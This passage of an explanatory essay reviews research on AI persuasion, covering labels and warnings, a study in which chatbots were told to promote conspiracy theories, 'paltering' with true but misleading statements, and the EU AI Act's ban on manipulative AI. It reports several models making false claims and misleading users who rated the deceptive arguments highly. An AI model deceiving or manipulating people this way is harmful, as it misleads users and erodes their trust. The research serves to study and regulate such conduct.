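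AI messages also seem to persuade people even when they are labelled. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence. More informative warnings work better. Orchinik and Rand's short warning about AI persuasion cut a chatbot's effect by about half.

Fan and colleagues tested a longer lesson on 274 Americans. One group played a game in which they acted as a language model in training, and the other watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% interval 4% to 65%). If half of people would otherwise have agreed, the game would lower that share to about 37%. It made the chatbots less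 successful in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so it may have made people more resistant to good requests as well as bad ones.

Labels and lessons probably differ because a label only identifies the writer, which gives readers no reason to think a particular argument is wrong. A lesson about how AI persuades tells them what to check.

An honest campaign therefore loses little by disclosing that its canvasser is an AI, so it has a poor excuse for hiding this. Requiring labels would respect people's right to know whom they are talking to, but it would give them little protection because the labels wouldn't change their opinions much.

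### True statements that mislead

A rule that AI must be accurate would directly address the content of persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

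The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the AI's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory. The researchers allowed the models to lie in every row except the third.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
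| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 3.6% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. Telling it to be accurate made it more than 60% less effective at promoting them and barely changed how well it refuted them. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote a theory and argued against it, so people ended up believing it less. Developers can evidently build models that resist this kind of misuse, but the other three newer models in these experiments usually complied.

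Under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o did not make the case for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing the other side. In the rest it did try, and still had 64% of the effect of the standard version. Costello and colleagues call its method paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot can mention a real government cover-up from the 1960s, leave out the evidence against the theory under discussion, and let the reader conclude that the theory is true.

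An accuracy rule is therefore useful but incomplete, because a fact-checker may go through a misleading conversation line by line and find nothing wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues' test can still catch paltering, because selected facts can misrepresent the evidence as a whole. But this requires judging the whole argument, which is much harder than checking a claim.

People talking to an AI are poor judges of whether it is manipulating them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial when it promoted a conspiracy theory than when it refuted one. A company that relied on user ratings to detect manipulation might conclude that the misleading version was better.

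A correction worked in the first experiment. After the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its original level. But the people responsible for the deception corrected it immediately, which a persuader outside an experiment would have no reason to do.

The researchers studied people who were already unsure and asked them again straight afterwards, so these results don't show that AI could convince a confident sceptic or that the new beliefs would last.

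### Why effect size does not settle legitimacy

Standard GPT-4o moved belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points whether it argued for or against the theory. Anyone who judged the conversations only by the size of this effect would have to consider a lie supporting the theory as acceptable as an honest rebuttal.

In Velez and colleagues' trial, the open conversation about basic income had about ten times the effect of the hidden arguments, and it is also easier to defend. They conclude that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

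To explain the difference, El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. Deceiving someone wrongs them even if they don't change their mind, so using false identities on Reddit would have been wrong even if it had persuaded nobody. Honest persuasion can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

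Effect size does matter for the second kind of harm. A method that changes a million decisions for the worse does more damage than one that changes ten, and a regulator with limited staff should deal with the more damaging one first. Sunstein's overall assessment of an act depends both on how manipulative it is and on whether the person behind it is well informed and has the target's interests at heart. A graphic warning that saves smokers' lives may be acceptable for its effect on their welfare and still objectionable for how it treats them.

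Legitimacy matters to a forecaster mainly because it affects which methods people will use. A government that accepts the publicity principle will not run a chatbot with a hidden agenda, and a company that fears exposure may not either. This is a reason to give the hidden-agenda scenario a lower probability, but not to lower the estimate of the chatbot's effect if somebody ran it.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

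Legal systems rarely ban manipulation as such. Sunstein says this is because manipulation has too many mild and familiar forms, from advertisements to romance, for a general ban to work. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech is another obstacle, especially in politics.

The European Union's AI Act deals with this by banning manipulation only when it is likely to do serious harm. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft from 2023, and the final wording of Article 5 is very similar. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

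- An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and remains in force in December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidance on the ban on 4 February 2025. Under this guidance, lawful persuasion falls outside the ban, and regulators should judge harm case by case, based on its severity, scale and reversibility. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision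 on what the law means.

The ban covers much less than the philosophical tests do. An ordinary tax letter or a default on a paper form involves no AI, so it falls outside the Act even if it is manipulative. A disclosed canvasser with accurate arguments would probably count as lawful persuasion. The Reddit accounts were plainly deceptive, but most of the experiment took place before the ban applied, and a regulator would have had to show that being persuaded by a fictional person was likely to cause significant harm.

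The chatbot with a hidden agenda is the most important borderline case. The Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of physical health, mental health and money. That description easily covers a chatbot that tricks people into a ruinous investment, but it might not cover one that shifts their views on basic income, even though such a chatbot fails the publicity and hidden-influence tests.

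Proof would also be difficult. With an average shift of only 0.034 standard deviations, nobody could identify a particular user who voted differently because of the chatbot. The Act also protects groups of people, so a regulator could try to rely on a comparison of users with and without the slanted version, if it could get the data from the company.
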